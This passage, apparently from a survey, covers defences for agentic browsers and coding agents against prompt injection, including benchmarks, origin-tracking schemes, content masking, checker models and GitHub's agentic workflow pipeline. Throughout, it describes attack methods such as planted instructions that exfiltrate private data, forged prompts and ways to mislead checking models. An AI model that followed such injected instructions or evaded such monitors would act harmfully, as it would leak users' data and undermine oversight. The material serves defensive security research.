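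An attacker can combine these movements to steal data. A planted instruction enters the conversation, the agent fetches private data from a site where the user is logged in, and it then opens an address that sends the data to the attacker. Restricting the agent to approved domains did not always prevent this. Trail of Bits had an agent open made-up subdomains of an approved site, and the lookup requests leaked the data, much as ping had leaked keys from Claude Code.

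One remedy is to run the agent in a separate browser with none of the user's logins, but then it can't send email from the user's account. For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the conversation. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content the agent has read. With no origins on the list, the agent could contact any site. With one, it could contact only that origin, and with two or more it could contact none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model's output.

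This would stop the theft, since the attacker's page and the private page would both be on the list. It would also stop the email about the article, because once the agent had read the news site, it could contact only that site. The rule suits an assistant that answers questions about one page better than an agent that works across several.

### Seven agentic browsers in early 2026

Commercial browser agents drew the boundary between websites in quite different places. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of them in late January and early February 2026. They built simple websites on which a fictional Alice named animals she liked, so they could tell from an agent's answers which pages it had read.

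They asked what each agent read, including frames and tabs from other origins, hidden parts of a page and text the user had typed. They also asked what it would do on a page, whether it would follow instructions written there, and how much of a conversation carried over from one tab to another. They tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages.

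| Product | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after a January update | No |
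| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The products that read no frames from other origins also ignored frames from the same origin, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Copilot in Edge did not seem to detect frames at all, but it freely read several tabs at once. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run new JavaScript inside any page or frame, because it is a browser extension with access to every site.

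Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. A malicious page displays a sensitive page in a frame and includes an instruction to put a summary of everything into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both pages and fills in the form, which automatically submits to the attacker. This attack has limited reach today because most sites with private data do not allow other sites to display them in frames, or do not recognize the user's login there. The researchers also made a frame steal from the page around it, which is more worrying because ordinary pages often contain frames from advertisers.

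Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities. The researchers did not find an instruction that these agents would obey, but they had not tried hard. In their basic test, they asked the agent to do what the page said, and three of the agents refused because of their training. For these products, the separation between websites depended entirely on the model's resistance to injection.

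The researchers say Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair objection about how likely the theft was, but it doesn't address the point that nothing outside the model would have prevented it. Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. Mozilla's response is unclear. The paper lists its browser, Firefox, among those that had not replied, while the FAQ that Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April 2026 lists Firefox both as not having replied and as having declined.

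The tests show what each agent did but often not why. A model may refuse to do something that the software around it permits, and a better-written attack could then change the result. Firefox is an exception because it shows the user the prompt it sends to the model, and that prompt leaves out frames. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but not in the final tests, so its restriction may have depended on the model.

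Some risks arise without prompt injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier conversations about other sites, so if a user once asked about a phishing page that imitated their bank, the agent might later give the page's false telephone number as the bank's own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for the time being.

### Messages between the page and the agent

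Lee and colleagues studied a different weakness, which depends on the software around the model. They examined two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. Most of them keep the agent in a background process, which communicates with the language model and receives the prompts that the user types into a separate task panel. A small helper script runs in each page's renderer and exchanges messages with the background process.

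This division is sensible because hostile pages never share a process with the agent. The researchers then assumed that an attacker had exploited a browser bug to take over the renderer of a malicious page. In an ordinary browser, site isolation would confine the attacker to that page's site.

In these products, the background process accepted prompts without checking who had sent them. Its developers had assumed that only the task panel would send prompts, but a captured renderer could send them too. The agent, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, would then carry them out on any site where the user was logged in. The products also kept sensitive data in storage that the helper scripts could read, so a captured renderer could read it as well.

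Forged prompts worked on eight of the nine products. The exception was WebPilot, which only summarizes pages and cannot take risky actions. All nine exposed stored data. Seven exposed the key to the user's language model account, and five exposed past conversations. In one demonstration on a test server, BrowserOS opened a paper that the user had submitted to a conference and sent its abstract to the attacker.

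The attacker needs a working browser bug, and most people who write malicious pages do not have one. But such bugs are fairly common. Lee and colleagues counted 295 reported Chrome vulnerabilities from January 2023 to December 2025, and on average at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer. The researchers used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and those bugs would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. However, Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run on Chromium versions weeks or months behind on security fixes.

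The researchers give four design guidelines:

- Check where each prompt came from. The browser process already attaches the sender's origin to every message, and a captured renderer cannot change it, so the background process only has to accept prompts from the task panel alone.
- Control access to stored data. Page renderers should have no direct access, and the background process should hand over only items on a list of safe ones, such as the user's choice of color theme.
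- Give renderers as little information as possible. The extension Sider let its helper scripts read the account key to test whether the model was available, which the background process could have done itself.
- Preserve the integrity of the user's prompt, so that text on a web page cannot override it.

The first two apply complete mediation and least privilege, and ordinary code can enforce them. A product can easily lose such protection in a redesign, as BrowserOS did. After the researchers' report, its developers moved prompt handling to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a malicious web page could send forged prompts to this server too, without first exploiting a browser bug.

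The last guideline is harder to follow because the agent has to read web pages. Lee and colleagues kept web content away from the model that plans the task, and had another model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. They tested this on 100 web tasks with injections that told the agent to open another address. For BrowserOS, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 0%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 20% to 14%. For the extension Nanobrowser, the attack success rate fell from 52% to 0%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 27% to 29%. In BrowserOS, 85 of the 100 attacks failed once the planner could no longer see web content, and the checking model caught the other 15.

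These attacks were simple, and the researchers had not tuned them to fool the checking model. That model also receives the agent's reason for each action. Since the agent has read the page, an attacker could try to use the page to get the agent to write a persuasive reason.

### Chrome's lists of sites

In December 2025, shortly before Google launched a browsing agent in Chrome, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described a design that limits the agent to certain sites for each task. The browser keeps two sets of origins:

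- Read-only origins, whose content the model may see.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

Data may flow from any origin in either set to any origin in the second set. For the email about the article, the news site belongs in the first set and the mail site in the second. The agent can take the summary from the news site to the mail site, but it cannot post the user's mail as a comment on the news site. Chrome also hides from the model any frame whose origin is in neither set, such as an advertisement beside the article.

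The planning model proposes new origins during a task, and a gating function decides whether each one is relevant. Because the planning model reads web pages and may be compromised by an injection, Google keeps web content away from the gating function. An attacker can still influence which origins the planning model proposes, and the gating function might approve one whose domain name sounds relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that it was unclear how Google judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

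A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. The critic resembles the classifier in Claude Code, which also does not receive tool results or the agent's explanations. Its restricted input makes the critic harder to deceive than the checking model that Lee and colleagues built, but it also has less information about the page, so it could easily approve a plausible click on the wrong item.

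A web address can carry private data out, so Chrome uses ordinary code to restrict addresses written by the model to known, public ones. This blocks a made-up address that contains the user's name. But if the gating function let the agent visit a stranger's site with 1,024 known pages, the site's owner could still learn up to ten bits from the agent's choice of page.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. The model cannot read the password directly. For purchases, messages and similar steps, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to take over. So the email to Maria would normally need approval from her colleague Emma, even though both sites were on the lists.

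Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, and Parker said that Google would adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. The agent, called auto browse, became available on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In tests Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran around that time, Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins. The lack of a read-only set could explain this, although Chrome may also have treated a page the user asked about as deliberately shared.

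Google Cloud has since described the design in similar terms, as limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task. It is unclear whether the separate read-only set is now in use. The agent's reach has also grown. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google connected its assistant Gemini Spark to Chrome, where it can use logged-in accounts and saved credentials with the user's permission. The gating function's decisions about which sites to allow into a task matter more as the agent gains access to more accounts.

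### Asking the user at each crossing

An alternative is to let the agent visit any site but stop it before it moves data from one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, SOPGuard, and a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure the problem.

In the main test, the user first has the agent do a task on a page with private data, such as an airline account. That data is still in the agent's history when the agent visits another page, where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal it. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, most of them imitations of real sites. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

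All five products that Wang and colleagues tested failed often. Atlas, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the leak rate averaged about 20% when the attacker wrote on an imitation of Reddit, but 98% when the attacker owned an online form. Agents routinely fill in forms, so a request for private data probably seems less suspicious there. When the researchers used a model to refine the attacks automatically, the average for Reddit rose to about 54%.

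In another test, without an attacker, a page contained a frame from another site with private data, and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied data from the frame every time, with each of three models. The request all but asked for this, which makes the result less alarming. When the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained an injection, it never carried private data from one to the other.

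SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the system identifies the earlier data it drew on and gives it the same labels. Before the agent types text into a page, ordinary code compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, a pop-up shows the two origins, and the user can approve or deny the action.

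With SOPGuard installed in BrowserOS, the violation rate fell to zero in both kinds of test. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in utility. Attack detectors were much less reliable. Of the five they tried, WebSentinel missed the fewest malicious pages, at most 1%, but it raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

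SOPGuard's weak point is how it labels new text. If it used the labels of the whole context, as FIDES does, it would raise an alarm on almost every site after the first. It therefore asks the agent's own model which data that model used, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base.

Wang and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by comparing the correct set of labels, O, with the model's set, O′:

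|O ∩ O′| / |O ∪ O′|

A score of 1 means that the sets are identical. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. The effect of a labeling error depends on where the agent sends the text. Suppose a summary draws on an airline account and a forum, but the model labels it only with the forum. SOPGuard still stops the agent from posting the summary to a third site, because the label does not match that site, but it lets the agent post the summary to the forum, which exposes the airline data.

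An attacker can try to cause this error by planting text on the forum to convince the model that the summary came only from there. In 100 test cases, hand-written attacks of this kind hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly after many more attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

### Permitted sites, wrong data

Even with perfect labels, a rule about origins isn't enough to determine whether a transfer is right. Wang and colleagues mention a user who wants to send a shipping address from a shop to a trusted contact on the chat service Discord. Suppose the shop's account page also shows the user's saved card details and past orders. An agent that makes a mistake or follows an injection may also include the card details in the message.

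An origin rule bases its decision on two things:

decision = f(origin of the source, origin of the destination)

The address and the card details have the same source and the same destination, so the rule must treat them alike. It also can't distinguish the trusted contact from a stranger on Discord. Anthropic's allowlist for Cowork had the same gap.

The designs would handle the examples as follows, if Chrome used both sets of origins:

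| Transfer | Trail of Bits' proposed rule | Chrome's two sets | SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article summary to the mail site | Blocks it | Allows it, with confirmation before sending | Asks the user |
| User's mail to a comment box on the news site | Blocks it | Blocks it | Asks the user |
| Shipping address from the shop to Discord | Blocks it | Allows it, with confirmation before sending | Asks the user |
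| Card details from the shop to Discord | Blocks it | Allows it, with confirmation before sending | Asks the same question as for the address |

SOPGuard's pop-up identifies the shop and Discord, which the user already expects to see. A careful user might still notice the card details before approving the message. A preview of the exact text and the recipient would let the user check what is being sent and to whom, though approval fatigue would remain a problem.

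Origin rules can also interrupt harmless work. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival system, describes a task in which the agent checks a discount by entering a product's name from a deals website into a shopping search engine. The name is public, and the user's request requires the transfer, but SOPGuard still asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. Across the whole benchmark it asked only about once for every five completed tasks, so the larger concern is what it let through.

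In a test that assumed an attacker controlled the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This test is much harsher than SOPBench and includes harmful actions and leaks within a single site, which SOPGuard was not built to stop. In one attack, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard did not request approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

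## Web pages that mix trusted and untrusted content

A rule about origins cannot stop an attack that begins and ends on one website, and many ordinary pages allow such an attack. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from an online shop. The product page contains the shop's menus and buttons, customers' reviews, and advertisements. In one review, an attacker named Eve tells the agent to reply with Alice's credit card details. The review, the reply box and the purchase button all have the same origin.

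Office tools are easier to protect because each has a fixed meaning. For example, send_email always sends an email, so a developer can write a rule for it before the agent reads anything. A browser agent mostly has general tools such as "click" and "type". The same click might buy the tie, post a reply to Eve or open an advertisement, depending on the page. A security system has to read the page to tell these apart, and the page includes Eve's text. Villa and colleagues call this the web entanglement problem.

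Browsers store each page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM). The shop's page might have one branch for the menu and another for the reviews, with each review as a smaller branch inside it. Some defences use this structure to separate the shop's content from everyone else's. Others apply rules to the requests that the browser sends to the site, or put them in a program that a model writes before the agent visits the site.

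### Hiding the untrusted parts

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide untrusted text from the agent. The site's owner marks every element whose content they cannot vouch for, such as a review, a username or another seller's listing. Before the agent sees the page, a script replaces the content of each marked element with a placeholder such as "merchant-name:3". The agent still sees the menus, buttons and layout, which is enough to sort a list or open a settings page.

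When the agent needs to know what a placeholder hides, it asks a quarantined model a question about that element and chooses the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from a list. Typed answers keep instructions out for the same reason as in the agents that Jacob and colleagues built. This agent can handle a wider range of tasks because it writes its own questions as it works, while those agents could send only the values that their developers had planned for.

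The agent must set a range for each number, can offer at most ten options in a list, and can ask about each element at most five times per task. Five choices among ten options carry about 17 bits, or two characters of text, though numbers can carry more if the agent sets a wide range. The agent writes the options without seeing the hidden text, so an attacker can't add words to the list.

The guarantee assumes that the site owner keeps other people's text from running as code on the page and does not attack the agent. It also assumes correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues marked the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site, because one rule can cover every element of one kind, such as comments.

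The researchers built ten test websites, including a bank, a forum and a job board, with ten tasks on each. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted content. With each of three models, the agent completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to look through. The test conditions were favourable, since the researchers had designed the pages and labelled every element.

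A harder test used 41 kinds of GitLab task from WebArena, a benchmark that runs working copies of several websites. The agents still completed most of the tasks they could do without masking. Four kinds of task were impossible because they needed free text from a hidden element, such as the email address of a project's top contributor. For these, the agent could declare the task unsolvable and then request a text answer, which the user had to approve, edit or reject. This restored task completion to the undefended level. It also relies on the user to spot injections, although an email address is much easier to check than a shell command.

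Nikolić and colleagues tested attacks with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. Because its original attacks no longer worked on recent models, the researchers wrote stronger ones. They put the injection in a bug report that the agent had to read to decide which of two comments to post. Against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4, 17% of the attacks succeeded, and with masking none did. Better attacks could succeed more often against the undefended agent, but with masking they would still have to pass through the typed answers.

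A false answer from the quarantined model can still do damage. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to the project "dotfiles". Masking hides the project names from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each project in turn is "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. An attacker could give a project a name that makes the model answer yes, and the agent would invite Marko to the wrong project. The researchers suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. When the user gives an exact name, ordinary code could compare it with each project name, so that no model would have to read the attacker's text.

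The guarantee no longer holds if untrusted content is labelled as trusted. In a test that marked the bug report as trusted, 6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8% for a defence that only warns the model in its prompt. The test was too small to tell the two rates apart.

Many owners will never label their pages, so the researchers also had a model write the labels. To protect this model from injections, they removed all text from the page and left only its structure, such as the names developers give to its parts. Compared with human labels, the model missed none of the untrusted kinds of element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Automatic labels therefore reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since a single missed element can let an injection through.

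### Judging each element by its path

Villa and colleagues designed Prismata to work without help from site owners. It relies on each button's position in the DOM tree. The path to a button runs from the root through every element that contains it. On the shop's page, the path to Alice's account settings might pass through the header and a menu, both written by the shop, while Eve's review is on another branch.

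For each button, link and form field, Prismata gives a model only Alice's request and the path to that element, and the model decides whether the task needs it. Eve's review cannot affect the decision about account settings because the model does not receive the review. Buying a tie does not require a new password, so Prismata disables the settings button.

Some paths contain other people's text. For example, the button for sending a direct message may be inside a profile section that also contains a display name. Prismata therefore works through each path from the top down and has the model label each element before giving it the contents. If the shop's developers named the section "user-profile", the model labels it as user content before it receives the display name. Everything inside inherits this label, and trust can never rise further down the path, as in Biba's rule.

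Each element e then gets the stricter of the two resulting permissions:

permission(e) = min(permission from the task check, permission from the path labels)

Another model, which receives only the user's request, chooses which sources of content the task needs: the developer, other users, or outside sellers or advertisers. Ordinary code removes everything else from the agent's view. If the task needs untrusted content, the code makes that content read-only, and it rejects actions on disabled elements. If Alice asks for any bow tie, the code can remove the reviews. If she asks for the best-reviewed one, the agent can read Eve's full review but cannot use the reply box.

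Masking gives stronger protection in the second case because Prismata lets the injected words reach the model that acts. Under Prismata, Eve could still persuade the agent to buy a different tie or to misuse anything else the task requires, such as the checkout form.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in WebArena with an agent running GPT-5.4 mini, using pop-ups designed to make the agent click through to a malicious site. Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, averaged over three kinds of pop-up. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, about one-ninth fewer. Pop-ups are probably an easy case, since few tasks need advertisements and Prismata can delete them. An injection in a review that the agent had to read would have been a better test of the read-only rule.

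The design also depends on how real pages are built, so the researchers surveyed popular ones. They report surveying more than 1,500 sites, but their description of the method lists one page from each of 2,832 domains and an equal number of pages from recorded browsing tasks. Language models found 90,408 paths to untrusted content on these pages. Only 1,086 of these, or 1.2%, led on to something an agent could click or fill in. On 94 of those, nothing earlier in the path indicated that untrusted content was coming, so an attacker's text could influence both checks.

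The paper describes these 94 as about 0.1% of all 90,408 untrusted paths, but most of those paths end in plain text, where this problem cannot arise. The 94 make up 8.7% of the 1,086 paths where it can. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 are serious. An attacker who can choose the website could look for one of these, though the injected text would affect only the elements beneath it.

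Prismata's models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. An expert spent about an hour labeling each of 20 pages by hand. The expert would have blocked between about 1% and 7% of the elements that Prismata left available, depending on the model.

### Checking requests to the website

When an agent makes a purchase or changes a password, the browser sends the website a request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and sites use to communicate. These requests have more stable meanings than clicks. On GitLab, for example, one particular request always adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggers it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a browser extension to check every request and block those that the task does not need.

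The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that lists what each security-relevant request means. They or another trusted party also write rules, such as one that allows Amazon orders up to a chosen amount. When the user asks the agent to check out only if the total is under $50, a model selects this rule and fills in the limit. The model receives only the user's request and the available rules, with nothing from the page. The user confirms the choice, and the extension compares the limit with the total on the checkout page. An agent could still place two orders of $49 each, so the extension can also count orders.

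To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. With rules that allowed only reading and writing issues, the extension blocked all 12. In a separate test, leading models chose the right rules for over 94% of tasks. The checks made page loading 7.25% to 15% slower, depending on the length of the sitemap.

All 12 attacks needed a request that the rules did not allow. In Alice's case, rules for shopping would likewise block the agent's reply to Eve. But if Alice had asked the agent to post a review of the tie, the rules would have allowed reviews. ceLLMate does not check what the agent writes in them, so the agent could leak the card details in a review. If the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection that the model and the browser already provide.

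### Plans that do not depend on the page

Foerster and colleagues' design requires nothing from site owners, because the planner writes all its steps before any model looks at the screen. This makes the plans long, since they must allow for whatever the screen might show. An average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo's typed tools. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

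An isolated agent reportedly kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs and browsers. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, of which the isolated agent completed 62 when a task counted as done if any of five separately written plans worked. With one plan per task, it completed 31. A real assistant would need a way to tell which plan would work before running it.

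A plan made of clicks also doesn't specify what each click will do, which is why the fake cookie notice worked. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM stopped only some versions of that attack. A second model could not reliably catch fake notices without also flagging real ones.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with a typed interface for each website, a set of functions such as search_products and add_to_cart with declared inputs, outputs and effects. A browser agent would then have named tools, as an office assistant does. For Alice, a model could write a program that searches for bow ties, sorts them by average rating and orders the top one. No model would read a review while the program ran, so Eve's instruction would have no effect.

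The group went through 860 WebArena tasks by hand and judged that a fixed program could do 81% of them without using a model at run time. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, and none needed new steps partway through. The group assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy interface. Few sites have one, and the interface built into WebArena's forum supported only 33% of the forum's tasks.

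Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, who include several of the same researchers, built interfaces by hand for four WebArena sites. They compared their agent, Baya, with agents that choose one step at a time:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success on WASP | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with the browser and the same interfaces | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
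| Step by step, with the browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya was slow, but it completed more tasks than an unprotected agent with the same interfaces, so planning ahead did not reduce utility once the functions were in place. On GitLab, Baya completed 17.6 percentage points more tasks than an agent with Untrusted Content Masking. Both defences required someone to prepare the site by hand, but describing everything a user can do on GitLab, as Baya requires, takes far more work than writing the 15 to 30 labels needed for masking.

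Programs written without access to the live site often fail. For example, a shop's documentation might list a quantity as optional when the server requires it. Baya's planning model can revise a program up to three times, but it needs error information to do so, which opens a channel from the website back to the planner. An error such as "Invalid filter field: category" is harmless, but one that quotes a product description could contain an injection. Chow and colleagues therefore pass on only diagnostics generated by the trusted interface, which must not include anything from the site's stored content. The guarantee no longer holds if the interface breaks this rule.

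Using a model to write the interface functions automatically would bring a similar risk, because it could read an attacker's planted review while exploring the live site. Piet and colleagues warn that it might then write a get_reviews function that also sends data to the attacker, and every program that later called the function would leak data too. They recommend that people write or check the functions, or that developers derive them from the site's source code and from test accounts without strangers' content.

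### Recording who wrote each element

Site owners cannot label content they do not know about. Advertisers and other outside companies run scripts that add to a page while it loads, and the browser treats what these scripts add as the site's own. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) found that the browser's standard records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed on 1,270 real pages. Chrome's agent hides frames that come from unrelated origins, but this would not hide an advertisement that a script had written directly into the page.

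Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. It also uses web semantics, the browser's rules about what each kind of element can do. For example, a link can open a page and a form can submit data, but a paragraph can do neither. The planning model sees one element at a time, together with the user's request and a list of the steps so far that leaves out other elements' text. Ordinary code ties each decision to that element. If a paragraph contains an instruction to click a button elsewhere, the model can at most propose a click on the paragraph, which INTACT rejects. The system asks the user before it acts on any third-party element.

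Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 of the pages and instructed the model to obey any injection it read. Against a planner that read the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% led the planner to propose a step, which would still have needed the user's consent. Most of these attacks involved an attacker's "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form, so some users might approve it. On harmless tasks, INTACT would ask for consent in about one task in ten, rarely enough that users might still read the question.

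The median planning time rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds, though Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut it to about 12 seconds. A model judged the plans and rated 3.7% of the tasks as spoiled by isolation. That figure is uncertain because the model could not reach a verdict on a third of the plans, and the test did not run any of the plans.

INTACT could not find the best-reviewed tie for Alice, because its planner cannot compare elements. It also trusts everything the site's own server delivers, which would normally include Eve's review. Isolation would stop the review from triggering the reply box, but INTACT would not ask for consent before clicking a link inside the review. Masking treats all reviews as untrusted, whichever server they come from.

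### What site owners must do, and what mistakes cost

| Defence | What it asks of site owners | If a label or description is wrong | If the task needs untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Mark untrusted elements, or let a model infer them | An injection can reach the agent | The agent gets typed answers, or text that the user has approved |
| Prismata | Nothing | The agent may see or use something outside its task | The agent reads the text but cannot act on that part of the page |
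| ceLLMate | Publish a sitemap and, usually, rules | A harmful request may get through | The agent reads the text and may misuse permitted requests |
| Fixed plan of clicks | Nothing | It has no labels, but a misread screen can lead to the wrong branch | The text can select only among planned branches |
| Typed interface | Provide complete functions, or leave agent developers to build them | A function may do something undeclared | A quarantined model extracts values for a fixed program |
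| INTACT | Nothing | It may skip a request for consent | The text can inform only the decision about its own element |

Researchers disagree about whether site owners will do this labelling. Meng and colleagues expect them to, because developers already write Content Security Policies, which tell browsers where a page may load scripts from. Iqbal cites the same policies as a reason for doubt, because sites adopted them slowly and incompletely. Nikolić and colleagues point out that about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so labels on a fairly small number of large sites would cover much ordinary browsing. Smaller sites will probably need a defence that requires no work from their owners.

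Better labels would not help when a user asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. A typed interface cannot support this task because nobody can write the program before reading the email. Prismata's task check could not determine which buttons to leave on, and ceLLMate refuses permissions when a request is too vague to choose rules. Piet and colleagues would leave such tasks to agents that plan as they go, which carries risks. The approved text answers in Untrusted Content Masking are a more cautious option, in which the agent shows the user the boss's instruction and acts on it only if the user approves.

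## Coding agents that propose changes instead of making them

A coding agent has to do several things that an office assistant can usually avoid. It runs programs to test its changes. It installs packages of other people's code, which can run their own commands during installation. On an open project, it reads bug reports from strangers. An agent that maintains a website may also need a deployment key, a credential that lets its holder replace the live site. Because a command line can start any program on the computer, nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

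Most of what a coding agent produces is text in a version control system, which records every change. A developer can read a proposed change line by line, test it and discard it, or reverse it after accepting it, which isn't possible with a sent email. Designers can therefore let the agent work fairly freely in an isolated environment and concentrate their checks on what comes out of it.

Research on how to secure that place is scattered. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers into 17 categories, such as isolation, access control and limits on network traffic, and found that papers in different categories rarely cite one another. Researchers have almost never compared isolation with access control on the same tasks, so there is little evidence about which protects better. The threat is well documented. At the hacking contest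 Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants had to attack a coding agent through something it would encounter in ordinary use, such as a repository or a web page. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three target products, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

### From a bug report to a pull request

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs when something happens in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Many projects use it for continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds coding agents to this service. It left public preview on October 28, 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). A maintainer describes the task in plain English and sets the permissions, and a compiler turns this description into a fixed sequence of jobs.

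By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job runs with the same level of trust, so one program can read another's passwords. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), this shared trust is useful for predictable scripts but dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' text. The designers assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it should not, and would misuse the channels it is allowed to use. So they gave it no secrets and no permission to change the repository.

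Suppose a stranger reports that a public project's calendar function gives the wrong date in leap years, and the maintainer has set up a workflow to fix bugs. Under the default settings that GitHub's *Security Architecture* and related documentation describe, the report goes through these steps:

1. A job checks who is starting the run. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or higher can start one from an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), so a maintainer has to act on the stranger's report.
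2. An activation job cleans the text. It replaces links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)", makes hidden HTML comments visible and cuts off very long reports. An instruction in plain English survives this cleaning.
3. A gateway filters what the agent can fetch from GitHub. On public projects, it hides everything that does not come from an owner, member or collaborator. A trusted reviewer can let the stranger's report through by putting an approval label on it, which is an endorsement by a person.
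4. The agent works in a container on its own copy of the code, where it can edit files and run tests. It can contact only addresses on an allowlist. Its GitHub tools are read-only, and the credentials for GitHub and the language model stay in other containers, which make the authenticated requests on its behalf.
5. The agent asks for a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the project. The tool it calls only records the request. The system exports the agent's edits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, and a script blanks out any known secret values in the run's files.
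6. A detection job without write permission gives the request, the patch and the workflow's instructions to another AI agent. As GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes, this agent gives three yes-or-no answers: whether it sees a prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. A yes blocks the change or sends it for review, depending on the settings. If the check itself fails, the workflow stops.
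7. A write job, which runs no agent, applies the patch. It rejects any kind of action that the maintainer did not declare. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, it also rejects a second pull request in the same run, patches of more than 100 files or 1,024 KB, and changes to certain protected files. It then puts the changes on a new branch, a separate line of development, and opens the pull request as a draft. The agent cannot change the draft setting.
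8. A person reads the draft and decides whether to merge it.

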